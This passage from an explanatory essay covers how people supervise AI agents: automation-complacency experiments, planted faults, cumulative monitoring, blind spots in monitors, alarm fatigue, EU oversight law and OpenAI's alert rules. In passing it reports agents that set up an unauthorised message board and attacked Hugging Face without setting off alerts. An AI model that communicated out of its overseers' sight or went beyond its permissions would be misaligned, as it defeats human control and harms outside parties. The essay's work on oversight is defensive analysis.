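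The researchers' figure also has weaknesses. Only about 10 per cent of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 as the date by which every occupation could be automated. Those dates are hard to reconcile. This is a rare case where we can tell that people's judgements are unreliable without waiting for the outcome, though we can't tell from it whether they are too worried or too calm.

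The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey shows that the three judgements can diverge. The public expected AI to have a smaller effect on society by 2040 than experts did, but only 42 per cent thought its effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. The public seems to expect a less powerful technology that does more harm. People's fears may not shape their habits much. In the Yahoo News poll, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This needn't be inconsistent, because people know about AI disasters only from description but have direct experience of chatbots, much like the parents and doctors in Hertwig and colleagues' example.

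### Why the disagreement doesn't show who is wrong

If one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1 per cent and another puts it at 70 per cent on the same evidence, at least one of them has made a serious mistake, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. We can't settle it by averaging their estimates or siding with the experts either, because nobody has a record of past catastrophes that would show whose estimates to trust.

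Waiting to see what happens would only partly settle the disagreement. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1, 10 and 70 per cent, and none occurs. The first person had given that outcome a 99 per cent chance, the second 90 per cent and the third 30 per cent. The outcome would count against the third person, but not decisively, because the first person's estimate made it only 3.3 times as likely as the third's did. It would barely distinguish the first two (a factor of 1.1), although the second thought the danger ten times greater. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be useful.

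Being right about smaller questions may not make someone's estimates of long-term risk more trustworthy. Among participants in its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between how accurate people had been on the 38 settled questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. Thirty-eight questions over three years may be too few to reveal a weak connection, and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

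The forecasting errors matter here because some people thought the risk was small only because they expected AI to stay weak for decades. Results since 2024 have removed much of that reason. Others thought the risk was small because they expected people to keep capable systems under control. A high score on a maths test gives them little reason to change their minds, but an incident like the one Cotra investigated should give them more.

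## What helps people notice slow and joint failures?

Keeping capable AI systems under control depends partly on people noticing when one goes wrong. Psychologists have tested several ways to help supervisors do this, mostly in experiments where a single machine fails suddenly. Most remedies for slow and joint failures are based on arithmetic and have much less support from trials with people.

### Taking back the controls

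People's attention can drift from tasks that a machine handles, and handing those tasks back to them now and then may help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand over three 30-minute sessions while an automated routine handled the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, whether a person took over depended on how well they had been monitoring. Both arrangements improved monitoring of the automation.

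Ten minutes of manual work in an hour and a half is a small burden. But Parasuraman and colleagues followed participants for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so the experiment can't show how often someone would need to work manually over a period of months. Doing a task by hand also doesn't always expose a fault. Two of the Delft pilots corrected for ice without realising it. A programmer who writes some code herself may keep the skills she needs to judge an agent's work, but writing code won't reveal that two agents are interfering with each other.

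### Letting people see the machine fail

In the Berlin experiments with a simulated life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people checked a diagnostic aid more carefully if they had seen it fail during training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, then measured the effect of a single failure. They told their 88 participants, all engineering students, that the aid wasn't perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

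| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis if they hadn't seen a failure, compared with 2 of 44 if they had. With so few errors, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5 per cent of the time. But the records of what students checked also suggest that seeing a failure helped. In the longer sessions, students who had seen one opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, against 92 per cent for the others, and the difference lasted for the full two hours. The students who checked more took no longer over each diagnosis.

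A warning alone wasn't enough, since a fifth of the students who had only been told about possible errors still followed one. Explanations don't seem to solve the problem either. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on choosing job applicants, with 1,403 participants. Explaining the AI's advice didn't offset the harm when the advice was wrong.

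Showing people a failure may put them off a good machine. Trust in the Berlin aid dropped sharply after the early failure and stayed below the other group's even after many correct diagnoses. The students had to keep using the aid, but at work some might have abandoned it. They saw the same kind of failure twice, a wrong diagnosis that the readings contradicted. To prepare supervisors for slow failures, a trainer would probably have to show them a recorded decline and let them find out how late they noticed it.

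### Planting faults

Airport baggage screening software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a harmless bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners regular experience of catching and missing weapons. Many would otherwise hardly ever see one, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory study, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did.

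Planted faults also let an employer measure how well someone checks, which is otherwise very hard when the machine is reliable. If the insurance-claims supervisor catches 80 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. The insurer can also pay her directly for catching them. If it plants an error in one claim in 100 and pays $250 for each catch, it pays a careful supervisor an average of $2 per claim, instead of the $2,500 bonus it had to offer on nearly every claim when errors were very rare.

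Planted faults take up the supervisor's time, and somebody has to remove any that she misses. This is easy with a picture of a gun and harder with a command that an AI agent might run. She may also learn what the planted faults look like and stop noticing anything else. Because she expects more faults, she will probably raise more false alarms.

Most planted faults are single bad outputs, like the dangerous command that 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved. To test for slow failures, an employer could make a copy of the program slightly worse each week and see when the supervisor reports the decline. To test for joint failures, the employer could give the supervisor two outputs that are each acceptable but conflict.

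### Holding people to account

An easier remedy is to tell people they will have to justify their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with automation when they were accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) tested accountability with AI-generated text in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, people played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four posts about a clothes shop. Two contained mistakes, such as a claim that the shop was open 24 hours a day. Some participants had to check the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others had to do only a basic check, which no manager would review.

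In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, by 0.14 to 0.32 points for each one-point drop in felt accountability. But the effect on actual mistakes seems modest. Le and Kunz link accountability to accepting faulty output only through these complacency ratings. Taken at face value, their figures for the first three experiments imply that the laxer instructions raised the odds of accepting a faulty output by 6 to 32 per cent.

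Even this may overstate the evidence. Le and Kunz randomly assigned the instructions, but they analysed how accountable people *felt*. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions. The experiments were also single role-playing exercises, so they can't show whether people stay careful after months without questions from a manager.

Two of the later experiments bear more directly on failures that nobody is responsible for. In one, participants scheduled appointments for a clinic, and the more complacent ones were less willing to check the AI's output if they worked in a team, but not if they worked alone. In the other, participants handled a warranty claim, and the more complacent ones were more inclined to trust a wrong AI-written letter if the company judged them on following procedure, but not if it judged them on results.

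Le and Kunz recommend making people accountable for results. This suits work in which mistakes are found quickly. But when a program is wrong once in 1,000 claims, a supervisor who checks nothing gets almost the same results as one who checks everything, so their manager can't tell from results who is checking. The manager could instead plant errors and compare the share each supervisor catches.

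### Comparing with a fixed starting point

The insurance-claims supervisor can't tell from one week's 50 checks whether the program's error rate has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent. But over 26 weeks, she can expect 13 errors at the old rate and 26 at the new one. If the true rate were still 1 per cent, she would find 26 or more only about once in 1,000 such periods. If she plotted the total errors since a fixed date next to the number expected at the old rate, she would see the gap grow. CUSUM can detect the same gap automatically.

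The insurer could detect some changes much faster by running the same 500 old claims, with known answers, through the program every week. If the program always gives the same answer to the same claim, any difference must come from a change in the program, so the supervisor doesn't have to wait for chance variation to average out. AI agents can give different answers to the same request, so they would need several runs. But this test can't detect changes in the world. If thieves invent a new kind of fraud, a fraud filter will keep scoring 99 per cent on last year's cases, and the problem will show up only in checks of new cases.

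The cumulative chart and the fixed test are proposals based on arithmetic, which can't show whether a busy person will look at the results or act on them. In an encouraging related trial, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) asked 30 instructor pilots to fly simulated approaches with an aid that helped them handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half had a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, and they stalled less often and judged its accuracy better. However, the display showed current confidence rather than past performance, and a system's confidence may stay just as high while its performance gets worse.

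Other evidence from people is weaker. The programmers in the Python experiment may have benefited from seeing their earlier results, and the pilots in the icing test may have benefited from keeping their hands on the control column, but neither study can rule out other explanations.

### Adding up the whole

A history of each system's performance won't reveal a joint failure, so somebody has to measure the combined result. Suppose an ordering agent and a stock agent take over the invented warehouse, whose owner normally spends about $25,000 a week, give or take $2,500, to replace the goods it sells. Then the stock agent starts moving ten slow sellers to a back store each week, and the ordering agent refills each empty shelf with a new $200 batch that hardly anybody wants.

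| What the firm measures | What it finds | Does this reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's errors | None | No |
| Messages between the agents | None, since they affect each other only through the shelves | No |
| Spending in one week | About $27,000, within the normal range | No |
| Purchases minus the cost of goods sold, added up since the start | About $6,000 after 3 weeks and $26,000 after 13 | Yes, within a few weeks |
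| Shelf sensors compared with the full stock record | Empty shelves, but plenty in the back store | Yes, at the first needless order |

The running total works because the excess builds up while the ordinary ups and downs largely cancel out. Comparing the shelves with the stock record is quicker, but somebody has to think of doing it. The comparison also fails if the "full" stock record is compiled from the shelf sensors, which would give it the same weakness as the *Royal Majesty*'s alarm.

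A total can look normal while the system is failing. If the stock agent sells old goods at half price whenever the back store fills up, purchases and sales balance again, and the loss appears only in the firm's profits. If the firm caps spending at $25,000 a week, spending stays within the cap, but unwanted goods use up money that should have bought popular ones. The firm would need to watch several totals, and it still couldn't tell from them which agent to change.

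Counting messages is useless in this firm but would help in a case like OpenAI's, where agents were supposed to work alone and any message between them was a bad sign. Counting also works when nobody can read the messages. This could become important if communication between agents drifts beyond what people can understand, as Reid and colleagues warn it may.

All these measures require access to the whole system. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm gradually loses that access once its agents deal with other organisations' agents, and that control shifts to shared rules and public infrastructure.

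### Monitors with blind spots of their own

A supervisor who can't review everything her agents do can have another AI system review it. An automated monitor doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But people write the monitor's instructions about what to look for, and they often fail to foresee slow and joint failures.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested how AI models handle dangers outside their assigned task. Four language models read 64 invented radiology cases. Each case described a lump in the lung, which the instructions mentioned, and a second serious problem that the instructions left out, such as a dangerous kind of collapsed lung.

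| Instruction | Cases in which the model reported the second problem |
|---|---|
| Report all clinically significant findings | About 100% |
| Provide a detailed work-up of the lump | 8% to 53%, depending on the model |
| Report only the lump | 0% |

In the last row, the models were only following instructions. The middle row is more worrying, because a request for a detailed work-up doesn't rule out mentioning a life-threatening problem. People make the same mistake. In an earlier study that Shin describes, 83 per cent of radiologists searching a scan for lumps failed to report a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla. A supervisor and a monitor with the same narrow task may therefore miss the same thing.

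Shin also tested a remedy, in which a separate model with an open-ended instruction found every omitted problem in a set of 24 cases. With so few cases, it could still miss as many as one problem in eight. The gap ranged from minimal to complete across the seven models Shin tested, which were behind today's best. Current monitors may do better, but an employer can't assume so without testing its own.

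An open-ended instruction isn't enough to catch joint failures either. The second problem was always there in the text, but the ordering agent's records contain nothing wrong, so a monitor would have to read both agents' records together to have a chance of noticing the failure.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

A monitor that looks for anything unusual will also report many things that don't matter. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of faulty actions and, by mistake, 1 per cent of sound ones. How much an alarm means then depends on how often the agents go wrong:

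| Faulty actions | True alarms per 100,000 actions | False alarms per 100,000 actions | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

As the agents improve, the same monitor produces almost as many false alarms but far fewer true ones. People then respond to a smaller share of the alarms. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If supervisors did the same in the middle row, they would respond to 8 per cent of alarms and stop about seven of the 100 faulty actions, although the monitor had flagged 90 of them.

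Ignoring alarms because most of them are false would usually be a costly mistake. Suppose 11 out of 12 alarms are false, investigating one takes $2 of a supervisor's time, a missed fault costs $500, and she recognises 80 per cent of real faults. Each $2 investigation then saves an average of $33, so she should investigate every alarm. But after 30 false alarms in a row, investigating the next one probably won't seem worthwhile to her.

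A less sensitive monitor might therefore work better. Suppose it flags 70 per cent of faulty actions and 0.1 per cent of sound ones. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, 41 per cent of its alarms are true. Supervisors who respond to that share of alarms will stop about 29 faulty actions in 100, four times as many as before. But 30 faulty actions in 100 never trigger an alarm, so the more sensitive monitor would still be better for supervisors who reliably answered every alarm.

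### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Under Article 14, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to spot anomalies, override a system's output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

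Awareness seems to be a weak remedy, since the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis even after a clear warning. Article 14 requires more for systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition in public places. In most cases, two people must confirm a match separately. The separation matters because two-person crews who watched the same automated display missed as much as people working alone.

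Article 72 of the act deals more directly with slow and joint failures. It requires providers to collect data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues make the broader criticism that oversight rules list what people should be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

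Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies give agencies an excuse to use flawed algorithms, because a human is supposedly there to catch the errors and can take the blame for any that get through. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and then submit both for public review.

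Defenders of human oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who loses a welfare benefit may want a person to hear their objection and answer for the decision. This is a good argument for a right of appeal, but a weaker one for having an official approve thousands of decisions a week.

Others accept that oversight often fails and want to improve the conditions for it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers build deliberate pauses into AI agents' work, and that employers rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their skills. Early failures and short periods of manual control helped people in experiments, which suggests that such measures can help too. But those benefits lasted at most a few hours, so Green could fairly ask for evidence that they last in a real office. Without that evidence, an agency's oversight may be what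 Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls "procedural theater". The agency could provide it by planting faults and publishing how many its staff catch.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Noticing a failure achieves little if nobody acts on it. For example, in June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to agents' unauthorised message board and let the test continue. In August, the company said it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes longer-term changes.

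OpenAI now uses automated alerts to summon researchers and security engineers when its monitoring flags a model's action as dangerous. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

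In June the test continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. Under the 30-minute rule, a severe alert would stop the test unless somebody could show that it was harmless. The clearer escalation rules address a different weakness, which was that the leaders who handled the July repairs didn't know what other staff had already seen.

How well the rule works will depend on how many severe alerts are false. If there are ten a week and nine are false, staff who need the full half hour each time will spend four and a half hours a week clearing the false ones. They may then start clearing alerts too quickly, especially when a deadline is near and an expensive experiment is about to stop. The rule also can't help if no alert goes off, as in the days when the agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. That would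 remove the temptation to dismiss an alarm without checking it properly, but every false alarm would then stop the work.
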